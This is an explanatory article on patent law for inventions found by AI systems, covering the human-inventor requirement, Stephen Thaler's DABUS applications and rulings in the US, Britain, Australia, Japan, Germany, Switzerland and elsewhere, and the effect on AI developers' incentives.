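# Patent inventorship for AI-generated discoveries and its effect on AI developers' incentives

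## What a patent gives, and why it needs an inventor

A patent is a temporary exclusive right over an invention, and in almost every country the applicant must name a human inventor. For two centuries that requirement caused little trouble, because a person had nearly always thought of the invention. AI systems now propose molecules, materials and designs that none of the people running them had in mind, so these may have no human inventor. A discovery without one can be new, useful and valuable and still belong to nobody once it is public. The companies that build these systems have to decide what to do with discoveries they may be unable to patent.

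A lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, might want a better battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. Its staff ask a group of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, to find one. The agents search the literature, run simulations and return a compound that nobody at the lab had thought of, and the lab would like to own it.

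### The bargain

A patent is a trade between the lab and the public. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains the terms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The owner of a patent can stop others from commercially making, using, selling or importing the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes that description, usually 18 months after the first filing. When the patent expires, anyone may use the invention.

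The 20-year term runs from filing, so years of testing before the first sale use up part of it, though some countries extend the term where a regulator's approval caused the delay. Publication at 18 months also tends to come before the patent office decides, so an applicant who is refused has usually already told competitors how to make the product. Patents are territorial, so the lab must apply in each country or region and faces that place's rule on inventors.

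The usual justification for the trade is that knowledge is easy to copy. Any number of people can use a published recipe at once, and a copier has no research costs to recover. WIPO argues that without protection, inventors would hold back from bringing new things to market or would keep them secret. It is an open question whether that reasoning applies to a compound that AI agents found over a weekend. The first question on inventorship in WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper of questions for governments, is whether such inventions need patents at all.

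To be patented, an invention must be new, meaning it does not appear in the prior art, the body of everything already public. Under section 102 of the American patent statute, *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, prior art includes earlier patents, printed publications, public use and sales. One forgotten paper describing the lab's compound would defeat a patent on it, even if its authors never put the compound in a battery, and the lab could then claim at most the new use. An earlier application from another inventor also counts, even if it was still unpublished when the lab filed, so a literature search cannot rule out this problem.

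The invention must also be more than an obvious step from the prior art for a person of ordinary skill in the field, a requirement European lawyers call "inventive step". Under Section 103 of the U.S. Code, how the inventor arrived at the invention makes no difference to whether it is obvious. According to the revision note, long toil and a flash of genius are equally good. This seems to help when a machine finds an invention by trying ten thousand candidates, but the note ties the rule to obviousness alone, so it doesn't clearly help an applicant who has no inventor to name.

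When two people independently make the same invention, the first to file has the right to the patent. Under Article 60 of the European Patent Convention, which appears in the European Patent Office's *Persons entitled to apply for and obtain a European patent*, this holds only if the first application is published. The United States used to favor whoever invented first, based on when each rival conceived the invention and put it into practice, but it switched to filing dates for applications from March 2013. It kept a one-year grace period before filing, during which inventors' own disclosures do not count against them. In a country with no grace period, a conference talk about the electrolyte on the day before filing would make it unpatentable.

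### The inventor and the owner

Filing first helps only an applicant with a right to the invention, and that right starts with the inventor, the person who devised it. In industry, the inventor is rarely the owner, who holds the right to the patent. For example, a chemist's employer usually owns the patent on what the chemist invents.

In the United States, inventors transfer ownership by contract, and the contract's wording can decide who owns an invention. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior Univ. v. Roche* (2011) illustrates this. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow, had signed a Stanford form in which he agreed to assign his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to work at Cetus, a small company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To gain access to Cetus, he signed a company form containing the words "hereby assign".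 Working with Cetus employees, he devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford patented the method and years later sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights.

The appeals court ruled that Roche was a co-owner, so Stanford could not sue it. The court read the Stanford form as a promise to transfer rights later, while the Cetus form had transferred them immediately. Stanford argued that because federal money had paid for part of the research, the statute on federally funded inventions gave the university title regardless of the forms. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that rights in an invention have belonged to the inventor since 1790, and that anyone else's interest must, as a general rule, "trace back to the inventor".

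British law reaches the same commercial result without the employee's signature. Under section 39 of the *Patents Act 1977*, an invention that an employee makes in the course of normal duties belongs to the employer if those duties could reasonably be expected to lead to one. Most other inventions belong to the employee. For European patents, ownership depends on the law of the country where the employee mainly works. According to WIPO, employees in most countries keep the right to be named as inventor on the patent even when the employer takes all the other rights.

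Under American copyright law, an employer can be the legal "author" of what its staff write. Simmons, comparing the two regimes, observes that patent law has no equivalent rule. The person who creates the invention is the inventor, and the employer needs a written assignment.

So both the contract route and the statutory route depend on a human inventor. An assignment needs somebody to sign it, and section 39 requires an invention that an employee made. If nobody at the lab devised the electrolyte, even well-drafted contracts with all of its staff may have nothing to transfer. Stephen Thaler ran into the human requirement when most of the countries where he applied refused to accept his AI system, DABUS, as an inventor.

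Naming a human inventor also matters to applicants who file abroad and then in the United States, because they can keep the earlier filing date only if the two applications have a human inventor in common. Under its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US patent office (USPTO) will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application whose sole inventor is an AI tool.

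In *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) trace the requirement that an inventor be human to three old justifications for intellectual property: people deserve the fruits of their labour, creations express their maker's personality, and rewards encourage contributions that benefit society. They take all three to support the requirement. The labour and personality arguments do support it, since they don't apply when no person did the thinking. The argument from rewards seems to give weaker support, since a reward could also encourage the company that pays for the computing.

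### AI-generated and AI-assisted

Everything so far assumes that we can tell when no person devised an invention. In 2020, WIPO proposed calling an output "AI-generated" if an AI produced it without human intervention, and "AI-assisted" if there was material human intervention or direction. Under these definitions, the electrolyte might well be AI-assisted, because a person chose the problem and told the agents what to look for, which is a kind of direction.

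Patent rights depend on something narrower. The American test is conception, a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in the inventor's mind. The USPTO says this means a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", so a request for a better electrolyte is not enough. An AI-generated invention, then, is one whose solution an AI system produced without any person conceiving it. An AI-assisted invention is one that a person conceived while using an AI system, much as chemists have long conceived inventions while using spectrometers and databases. By these definitions the lab's compound is AI-generated, at least on the bare facts above.

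Real projects are harder to classify. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a legal analysis, places human involvement on a continuum from none to total. It describes cases where a person and an AI system keep adapting to each other's suggestions. After many rounds, nobody may be able to tell where the decisive idea came from. Simone (2020), in a statement to WIPO titled *Questioning the AI-Generated/AI-Assisted Distinction*, objected to the distinction itself and wanted more attention to who holds the rights in AI-assisted work, so that the people behind the machines are not overlooked.

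Neither objection removes the line, since a patent still needs a person who conceived the invention, but both show that the line can be hard to find. Patent offices do little to check. The USPTO presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors. The European Patent Office, as Shchetynin and colleagues explain, checks that the named inventor is a natural person but does not verify that the name is correct. Most jurisdictions do not require applicants to disclose how they arrived at the invention. If a competitor challenging the patent later discovers that the named inventor contributed nothing, a court may invalidate it.

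*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes judging a system's autonomy from a log of who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. King's purpose is scientific: to stop people overstating what their systems can do. A similar log would help a court decide who conceived a compound.

The inventorship problem also affects only some of the patents an AI company might seek. It can arise when the company seeks a patent on something its AI system found. When engineers devise a new way of training a model, they are the inventors, but the law may not allow patents on that kind of method. Many countries exclude mathematical methods and computer programs as such, while the United States has no specific exclusion for software. If a lab's AI agents devise a better training method, the lab has to show both that the method is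 the kind of thing that can be patented and that a person conceived it.

### The electrolyte in a real laboratory

The electrolyte story is close to current practice. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new solid materials that conduct lithium ions and could serve as electrolytes in future batteries. The search used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One agent looked for samples with odd results, guessed at the cause and proposed a follow-up experiment. Another looked for patterns across all the samples and extended them to untried compositions. Robots in a nitrogen-filled glovebox mixed and heated the powders, and the measurements went back to the agents for the next round. The campaign produced 352 samples.

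One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed (1.33%) had both good conductivity and a pure crystal structure, compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). This fourfold improvement is real but based on very few successful samples.

The researchers picked the family of materials, wrote the agents' instructions and defined success, and the agents picked the compositions. To patent a valuable composition, the researchers would have to show that one of them had conceived that particular compound. Their skilled work on the search would not by itself be enough.

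They would also be a long way from a product. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which uses the search for solid electrolytes as its running example too, points out that after a computer has designed one, somebody still has to be able to synthesise it, process it and manufacture it at the scale of a device. A company may not pay for those steps if anyone can copy the compound.

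A lab in this position has other options. It can keep the compound as a trade secret, which lasts as long as the lab keeps it confidential but gives no protection against a rival who finds the same thing independently. If a rival's chemist conceives the compound and files first, the lab may have to rely on whatever exception national law makes for prior users. Secrecy is also worth less if buyers can easily work out the compound from the battery. The lab can instead publish the compound, which makes it prior art and stops others, and generally the lab too, from patenting it. It can sell the battery before anyone else does and rely on the head start. Or it can file anyway, naming an employee as the inventor, and hope that no one challenges whether the employee conceived the compound.

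## Why courts in the United States, Britain and Australia refused an AI inventor

Thaler could probably have avoided the refusals by naming himself as the inventor. He filed two patent applications in Britain in October and November 2018, one for a food or drink container with a new shape and one for a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. He stated on both that he was not the inventor. When the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) asked who was, he named DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", an AI system that he built, owned and ran. He filed for the same inventions in the United States in July 2019, in Australia that September, and elsewhere.

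Thaler did this on purpose. The applications were a test case, as Lord Justice Arnold explained in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021). Thaler, the law professor Ryan Abbott and the patent attorney Robert Jehan were working together to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that a system's owner can patent them. Without the right to patent the inventions, recognition that AI can invent would have been worth little to a business.

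Justice Beach, the first judge to hear the Australian case, described how DABUS works in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). Thaler's earlier systems paired two neural networks. Random disturbances made one network produce candidate ideas, while the other scored them for novelty or usefulness and strengthened the best. DABUS uses many networks, each representing a concept in words or pictures. For example, one might cover "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". Disturbing the connections between the networks links them in new chains, and the system fixes a chain as a memory by withdrawing the disturbance. People helped with the early training by presenting basic concepts. Based on this description, Beach considered DABUS only semi-autonomous. The appeal judges later noted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022)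 that much of the technical description had never been in evidence.

No court checked whether DABUS had devised the container and the light. The UKIPO had no power to investigate Thaler's factual claims, the USPTO chose not to dispute them, and in Australia both sides agreed that Thaler was not the inventor. The judgments therefore settle the legal consequences if a machine invents something by itself, but they are not evidence that a machine did so in 2018.

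### The United States: "individual"

Thaler told the USPTO that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and that any skilled person could have built them from DABUS's output. American law requires an oath from the inventor, so he submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to himself. The USPTO treated the applications as incomplete, and a district court in Virginia agreed. Thaler then appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals.

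In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), three Federal Circuit judges decided the case on the meaning of the word "individual". Since 2011, Congress has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, but it did not define "individual". The judges therefore relied on a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a different statute, which held that the noun ordinarily means a human being and should be read that way unless Congress indicated another meaning.

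The Federal Circuit found that the patent statute supports reading "individual" as a human being. The inventor's oath must state that the individual believes "himself or herself" to be the original inventor, and Congress did not add "itself". The judges also relied on the Dictionary Act, a general guide to reading federal statutes, which extends "person" and "whoever" to companies "as well as individuals". That wording would make little sense if "individuals" already included companies.

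Thaler pointed out that Section 101 makes patents available to "whoever" invents something new and useful, and that the section on infringement uses "whoever" to include companies. The judges replied that Section 101 is subject to the statute's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor, and that a company's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on who can invent.

His better argument relied on Section 103's rule that the way an invention was made does not bar a patent. He argued that never granting patents for machines' inventions would break this rule. The judges held that the rule applies only to obviousness and cannot override a provision on who may be an inventor.

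Under this reasoning, even a much better system than DABUS could not be named as an inventor. The judges did not ask what conception is or whether a machine is capable of it, so evidence that AI agents now find things no human had thought of would not have changed the result. Only Congress, or a Supreme Court willing to interpret the statute differently, could change it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023, and in March 2026 it also declined to hear Thaler's separate case on copyright.

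### Britain: can a machine be an inventor?

The British definition gave Thaler more room for argument. Section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without mentioning a human being. Thaler argued that DABUS was the inventor of the container and the light because it had actually devised them.

Every judge who considered this argument rejected it, including all five UK Supreme Court justices in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Lord Kitchin's judgment began with the ordinary meaning of "deviser", a person who devises. Section 7 lists everyone who may receive a patent, starting with the inventor, and ends with the words "and to no other person". Anyone on that list must be able to hold a patent, and a machine cannot hold property. Section 13 gives the inventor a right to be named on the patent and requires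 an applicant to identify the "person or persons" believed to be the inventor. An earlier decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had also described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept.

The first judge to hear Thaler's British appeal thought that the requirement of an inventive step implied a human mind behind the invention, but Lord Justice Birss rejected that argument in the Court of Appeal, and Arnold agreed with him. The test is whether the invention would have been obvious to an imaginary skilled person, and real inventors often think their own inventions obvious. An examiner could apply the same test to something a machine produced. On this view, the lab's electrolyte could involve an inventive step even if it had no inventor.

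### Does the machine's owner own its inventions?

A lab needs a right to the patent and has little need for its AI system to count as an inventor. Thaler argued that owning the machine gave him that right.

Thaler relied on the second entry in section 7's list, which allows a patent to go to someone who, under a rule of law, already owned the whole of the property in the invention when the inventor made it. Employers get patents this way under section 39, but DABUS was not Thaler's employee, and he accepted that a machine could not sign an assignment. He instead invoked accession, an old doctrine under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. He argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, and that he had been the first person to possess them.

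Arnold's reply in the Court of Appeal is the fullest treatment of this claim. Accession works for physical things because only one person at a time can have exclusive possession of a calf, and that person is normally the owner of the cow. An invention is information, which any number of people can use at once, so possessing the machine does not bring exclusive possession of what it found. Abbott, arguing for Thaler, admitted that he knew of no case applying the doctrine to something intangible produced by a physical object. Birss had offered an example from legend, in which an Irish king ruled that a copied psalter belonged to the owner of the original, "to every cow her calf". Arnold thought this was only an analogy, and a poor one, because the abbot's claim to the psalter would have rested on having written it.

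Owning a device also does not always mean owning what comes out of it. Someone who takes a photograph with a borrowed camera may own the copyright, while the camera's owner does not. The owner of a mobile phone does not own all the data it transmits.

Arnold saw a further obstacle in the second entry in the list. It lets one person take a patent right that would otherwise belong to another, as an employer does with an employee's invention. A machine has no such right, so its owner cannot acquire one from it.

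The Supreme Court agreed on both points. Thaler had no inventor through whom to claim, and Lord Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending accession to ideas for new devices. The second point matters more to companies, because it means that buying the computers, writing the software and paying for the electricity do not by themselves give a British company the right to patent the output. It also fits oddly with the usual case for patents. Legislators grant exclusive rights because inventions are easy to copy, and the judges declined to infer such a right from ownership of a machine for the same reason.

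An AI's owner still has some protection while the invention stays secret. Arnold described an Australian case in which a man stole four twigs from a rival's orchard and grafted them to grow the rival's commercially successful nectarine. The court ordered him to hand over the wood grown from the grafts because he had taken a trade secret, though the rival did not own the genetic information itself. Birss thought that Thaler could sue for breach of confidence if a burglar read DABUS's output in Thaler's office and patented it.

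### Birss's dissent

Birss agreed that DABUS was not an inventor, but he would have let the applications proceed without a named inventor. He thought both sides had been "distracted by glamour" and that the case was about what a patent office may check.

Before 1977 an applicant in Britain had to name the true and first inventor and usually obtain that person's written assent. A committee reported in 1970 that the patent office could not verify such declarations and that honest mistakes could cost people their patents. Parliament then simplified the system, and under section 13 the applicant states who they believe the inventor to be and how they got the right to the patent. In a 1987 case about a Japanese company's applications, a judge held that the office did not have to be satisfied that the claimed right was good. The information goes on the public register, where someone with a better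 claim can find it and challenge the applicant's right.

Thaler had honestly stated his belief that no person had devised the inventions and had explained his claim to them. Birss thought section 13 required nothing more, and that the office should not rule on whether the claim was sound. Nobody else was claiming the container or the light, so the claim might never be tested, but Birss thought Parliament had accepted that consequence. He wrote that all inventors are people, but not every invention necessarily has an inventor. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys later supported his reasoning before the Supreme Court.

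He pointed out that if Thaler had falsely named himself as the inventor, the UKIPO would have accepted the form at face value and granted the patents. The UKIPO's own lawyer conceded that nobody would then have been likely to get the patents revoked, since under the 1977 Act only a person with a better right to a patent can attack it on that ground. A false name is therefore less risky in Britain than in the United States, where a competitor accused of infringement can argue in its defence that the patent names the wrong inventor. Arnold did not decide what should happen when an applicant lies, because nobody had suggested that Thaler had lied.

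The other two judges in the Court of Appeal, and then the Supreme Court, accepted much of the history. They agreed that the UKIPO should not investigate whether an apparently genuine statement is true, and that the bar is low so that honest mistakes do no harm. But Thaler had made no mistake about the facts and had no doubt about what had devised the inventions. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing distinguished an applicant who cannot say which person was the inventor from one who insists that no person was, and so puts a fact on the form that rules out a patent. Lord Kitchin held that if the office took everything Thaler said as true, it was left with a question of law, which it could answer without investigating anything. The office had been right to treat the applications as withdrawn.

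The majority's reading seems more natural, since section 13 asks for a "person or persons". But it leaves the problem Birss identified, because an applicant who truthfully states that no human devised the invention immediately loses the application, while one who falsely names a human inventor is usually believed.

### Thaler names himself

Thaler eventually filed a divisional application, which splits off from an earlier "parent" application and keeps its filing date, and stated on the inventorship form that he believed himself to be the inventor. The UKIPO refused the application. Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, dismissed Thaler's appeal on 1 September 2025 in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*.

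Mondaq's *UK High Court reaffirms AI cannot be inventor* gives two grounds for the decision. The parent application had already lapsed because Thaler never filed a valid inventorship form for it, so the divisional came too late and lost its status. Thaler also could not name himself as inventor instead of DABUS after maintaining for years that there was no human inventor. He argued that when he filed, the law was unsettled on whether an AI system could be an inventor. The law firm Pinsent Masons stresses that the question was narrow: whether, on the papers Thaler had given the office, his statement that he was the inventor was "obviously defective". The judge did not decide who had devised the container and the light. Thaler then asked for permission to appeal (Lambert 2025, *The End of DABUS*).

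The ruling shows the risk of calling a product an AI system's own invention and leaving the patent until later. If the company then names an employee as the inventor, its statement may be used as evidence against that employee's inventorship. The company cannot simply start again, because a new application has a new filing date, and its own earlier publications may be prior art by then.

### Australia: a win and a reversal

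Thaler won once in court, in July 2021, when Beach held that an AI system can be an inventor under Australian law. The Australian statute doesn't define "inventor", and Beach noted that words of this form often name things as well as people, as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" do. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations. He also asked why the idea of an inventor should stay fixed if the idea of an invention can evolve.

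Beach thought that the patent office had confused inventing with owning. Only a legal person can apply for or hold a patent, but that does not show that only a person can invent. He read each entry in section 15, Australia's list of who may receive a patent, as a separate route. One covers a person who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", and he took "derives" broadly, so that the inventor need never have owned anything. Thaler owned and controlled DABUS and had got the inventions from it, which at first sight gave him title. Beach did not have to make a final ruling on title, because the case was only about whether the application could name DABUS as the inventor.

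Five judges of the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, sitting as a Full Court, unanimously reversed his decision in April 2022. They read section 15 as tracing every right to a patent back to the inventor. A person who takes by assignment must take from somebody able to assign, and a person who derives title from "the inventor" must derive it from the inventor in the section's first entry, who is a human being. They also found that patent law, from the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624 through Australia's own patent acts, had assumed that a patent rewards a person's ingenuity. Older cases had spoken of inventors as persons without considering machines, and the judges did not treat those remarks as settling the matter. Because no human inventor was named, they did not need to decide whether Thaler owned DABUS's output. On 11 November 2022 the High Court of Australia, the country's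 highest court, refused leave to appeal, which ended the case.

The Australian statute does not define "inventor", so the word could mean only a human or could include a machine. Beach chose the broader reading based on the purpose of the patent system, while the Full Court chose the narrower one based on the structure of section 15 and on history. The structure is the stronger ground, because Beach's reading requires "the inventor" to mean a human in one line of the section and possibly a machine two lines later.

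### The policy argument

Besides his arguments about statutory wording, Thaler argued that inventions made by AI should qualify for patents because patents encourage people to innovate and to disclose what they find. Beach accepted a version of this, writing that recognising machine inventors would encourage computer scientists to develop creative machines and others to use what the machines produce. Since 2020 the Australian statute has also had an objects clause, under which the patent system is meant to promote economic wellbeing through innovation and the spread of technology. Beach thought that refusing patents to a whole class of inventions was at odds with that clause.

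The Australian patent office replied that patents exist to encourage human effort, and a machine needs no encouragement. This doesn't fully answer Thaler's argument, because the people who build and run the machine may respond to rewards even if the machine doesn't. A better reply was that Beach had no evidence that his interpretation would promote innovation.

The appeal courts refused to rely on the argument, but they did not say it was wrong. The Federal Circuit called it speculative, with no basis in the statute or in the record before the court. The judges added that the American constitution gives Congress the power to promote progress through patents, and that Congress had used that power by passing the statute they were applying. In London, Lord Kitchin accepted that incentives and disclosure raise real questions, which rapid advances in AI may have made more important, but he held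 that an appeal about the meaning of the 1977 Act could not answer them. The Full Court in Australia objected to Beach's method, warning that a judge should not settle on a desirable policy, read it into a statute and then describe it as the statute's purpose.

The Full Court also showed why legislators are better placed to make the change. If an AI system could be an inventor, somebody would have to decide who gets the patent and whether to keep judging obviousness by what a skilled human would find obvious. Candidates for the patent include the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the owner of the copyright in the code and the person who supplied the data. A court ruling on one application that named DABUS as inventor cannot settle all these questions, which the judges thought needed attention "with some urgency". None of the three appeal courts heard evidence on whether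 the human-inventor rule reduces invention or disclosure, so their rulings don't show its economic effects.

### What the courts left open

Because Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing, the courts did not have to decide a more common case, in which a person uses an AI system and claims the resulting invention as their own. The Federal Circuit noted that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. Lord Kitchin went a little further, saying that the outcome "might well have been different" had Thaler claimed in Britain to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". But nobody had argued that case, and his remark leaves open how much the user of such a tool must contribute.

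The Australian judges rejected Beach's assumption that if DABUS is not the inventor, nobody can patent what it produces. They said that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, so the parties could not settle it by agreeing that Thaler was not one. If anyone had pursued whether he was, the court might have had to consider that he owned the copyright in the source code, owned the computer and paid the running costs. The judges did not say how much weight these facts would carry. The facts alone look like weak evidence of inventorship, since the usual Australian test is whether a person materially contributed to the inventive concept.

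## How patent offices in other countries have ruled

Thaler has done somewhat better outside those three countries. South Africa granted him a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor, and judges in Germany and Switzerland let his applications proceed with him named as the inventor. The other offices and courts discussed here ruled against him.

Most of these cases began with an international application that Thaler filed in September 2019 for the container and the light. He filed it under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant file once and then pursue a patent separately in each member country. He named DABUS as the inventor and added that an AI had generated the invention autonomously, so each national office had to decide how to treat that entry.

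The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's judgment in *B-2532/2024* (2025) shows that the offices were free to disagree. The treaty covers filing and early formal checks, but each country decides whether to grant a patent. Under one treaty rule, an office may demand proof of who the inventor was only if it has reasonable doubts about what the applicant wrote. The Swiss judges thought that naming an AI system was reason enough for doubt.

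| Country or region | Body | Date | Ground | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office | 2021 | Formal check only | Patent in force on paper, with DABUS as inventor |
| Taiwan | Intellectual Property and Commercial Court | 19 August 2021 | Inventor must be a natural person | Court upheld the refusal |
| Europe | European Patent Office (EPO), Legal Board of Appeal, J 8/20 and J 9/20 | 21 December 2021 | Inventor must have legal capacity | Both refusals stand |
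| New Zealand | High Court | 17 March 2023 | Inventor must be a natural person | Court upheld the refusal |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court | 16 May 2024 | Inventor must be a natural person | Pending before the Supreme Court, according to a 2026 guide |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice | 11 June 2024 | AI cannot be an inventor, but Thaler may name himself as having prompted it | Court accepted Thaler's entry |
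| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court | 26 June 2025 | AI cannot be an inventor, but Thaler contributed enough to be one | Court told the office to resume examination |
| Europe | EPO, Technical Board of Appeal, T 0528/25 | 5 February 2026 | Form named Thaler while an addendum credited DABUS | Refusal stands; a further divisional is on file |
| Japan | Supreme Court, leaving a High Court ruling of January 2025 in place | 4 March 2026 | Only inventions made by natural persons are patentable | Final |
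| India | Patent Office | 15 April 2026 | DABUS cannot be an inventor; the container lacked an inventive step | Under appeal in the Delhi High Court |
| China | National Intellectual Property Administration | Current guidelines from 1 January 2026 | Inventor must be a natural person | Challenge pending in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court |

### The South African grant

South Africa's patent office checked whether the application's paperwork was in order. Unlike examiners in Europe or the United States, it did not assess whether the container and the light were new or inventive. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, an article from the Chinese intellectual property firm Kangxin, says the office also does not examine statements about inventorship in international applications, and that press coverage overstated the significance of the grant.

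South Africa's patent office granted Thaler's patent without considering whether a machine can be an inventor, so it gave no reasoning for a judge or examiner elsewhere to follow. The grant doesn't settle the question in South Africa either. A court there would have to consider it only if somebody challenged the patent or Thaler sued someone for infringing it. Until then, he holds a patent that is valid on its face in one country.

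### The refusals

The EPO refused both of Thaler's original European applications in January 2020. Its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusals in December 2021, in J 8/20 for the container and *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* for the light. The European Patent Convention gives the right to a patent to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title, so the Board concluded that an inventor must be someone who can hold rights. The rules also require the inventor's family name, given names and place of residence.

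The Board did agree with Thaler that the convention makes any new, inventive and industrially useful invention patentable, however it was made. It also remarked that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor. Thaler relied on that remark in a later case.

Japan's judges were stricter. The Japan Patent Office had ordered Thaler to replace DABUS with a person's name, and it dismissed his application in October 2021 after he refused. In court, he pointed out that the Japanese Patent Act defines an invention as a highly advanced creation of technical ideas using the laws of nature, without mentioning who creates it. He argued that a machine's output could therefore be a patentable invention, and that an application for one needed no inventor's name.

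In *2024 (Gyo-Ko) 10006* (2025), Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected the argument that a machine can be an inventor because the Patent Act does not rule it out. The court reasoned that patents exist only because the statute creates them, and the Act gives the right to a patent to a person who invents something. Its one exception lets an employer be the first owner of an employee's invention, but the employee is still a natural person. The official forms fit this reading, since an applicant may be identified by a *shimei* (a person's full name) or a *meishō* (an organisation's name), but an inventor must have a *shimei*.

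The judges concluded that the Act allows patents only on inventions made by natural persons. If no person invented the lab's electrolyte, the lab cannot patent it in Japan, no matter whom it names as the inventor. The EPO's Board, by contrast, had said that how an invention came about does not affect whether it is patentable.

Thaler warned that the rule would tempt applicants to name people who had invented nothing. He added that nobody could then challenge these patents for misappropriation, because only a person with an interest in the invention can do so and an AI system is not a person. The judges acknowledged that the Act was written without these problems in mind and left them to legislators, who would also have to decide whether a patent on an AI-generated invention should carry the same rights as an ordinary one. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's last appeal on 4 March 2026,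 as the software-law centre SOFTIC reported, which made the ruling final.

South Korea's patent office ruled against Thaler on the ground that both the Patent Act and Korean precedent limit inventors to natural persons, according to the Asian Patent Attorneys Association's newsletter, APAA (2024). The Seoul Administrative Court agreed, relying mainly on Article 33 of the Act. The Seoul High Court affirmed in May 2024, according to Kangxin's *High Court Reaffirms Artificial Intelligence*. The case then went to the Supreme Court, and Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists it as pending there.

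India's refusal is the most recent, and it is unusual because the official also judged the claimed invention itself, a container. The order is dated 15 April, according to the Indian patent firm Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026), but news of it spread in July 2026. Indian law allows the "true and first inventor", or someone who takes that person's rights, to apply for a patent, and it requires declarations about who the inventor is. The official found that DABUS lacks the legal status to hold the right, make the declarations or assign anything to Thaler. The official also found that owning the hardware and code did not entitle Thaler to the output, as the British judges had in response to his accession argument.

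The official also found that the container lacked an inventive step because it was obvious from the prior art and common general knowledge, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Thaler appealed to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to the patent office on 30 July 2026 and set the next hearing for 18 September. He has to overturn both findings to get his patent. If the judges decide the appeal on inventive step, they may say little about AI inventors.

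### Germany: a person who prompted the machine

German law once allowed inventions to be credited to a business, with no individual inventor. That changed in 1936, when the right to a patent moved from the applicant to the inventor. The leading modern case is the Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), which concerned the food container. The judges held that inventorship is a legal status as well as a fact about who found something. It brings the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, which lawyers call the inventor's honour, and only a natural person can hold these rights.

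Thaler named only DABUS as the inventor on the form he gave the German patent office, which rejected his application. He appealed to the Federal Patent Court and proposed four options, in order of preference. The first was to name DABUS, with himself as a contact address. The second was to name nobody. The third was to name himself and add to the patent's description that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. The last was to name himself with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

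The Federal Patent Court accepted only the last version, and the Federal Court of Justice agreed. It held that the note described DABUS as a means Thaler had used, so the form still clearly named one inventor and the extra words were legally irrelevant. It rejected the sentence about DABUS creating the invention because that sentence cast doubt on whether Thaler was claiming to be the inventor.

Thaler objected that the law was forcing him to make an untrue statement. The judges answered that a person can still count as the inventor when an AI system made the main contribution to the invention. A human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive in itself. They excluded work done on somebody else's instructions and contributions that made no real difference to the solution.

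The judges did not decide how close the person must be to the result. Making or owning the AI system might be enough, or the law might require a closer connection to the invention, such as specially training the system, starting the particular search, or choosing among the system's proposals. In the electrolyte example, a researcher who set up the search and picked out the compound would have a reasonable case under this ruling, but the judges did not say that this would be enough.

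They also relied on the claim that no system yet searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, citing legal publications from 2019 to 2023. The claim is hard to dispute if it means only that somebody built the system and switched it on. But it is little help with a campaign in which agents choose hundreds of compositions themselves, because the dispute would then be over whether the human influence was significant.

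The ruling let the application proceed but did not establish that Thaler had invented the container. The judges said the office could not verify in application proceedings whether his legal assessment of his own role was correct.

### Switzerland: recognising the invention

Switzerland's patent office refused Thaler's application in March 2024 because it could register only natural persons as inventors. In court, it added that merely owning an AI system did not make Thaler an inventor. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht agreed that the application could not name a machine as the inventor or leave the name blank, but it decided that Thaler was the inventor and ordered the office to continue examining the application on that basis.

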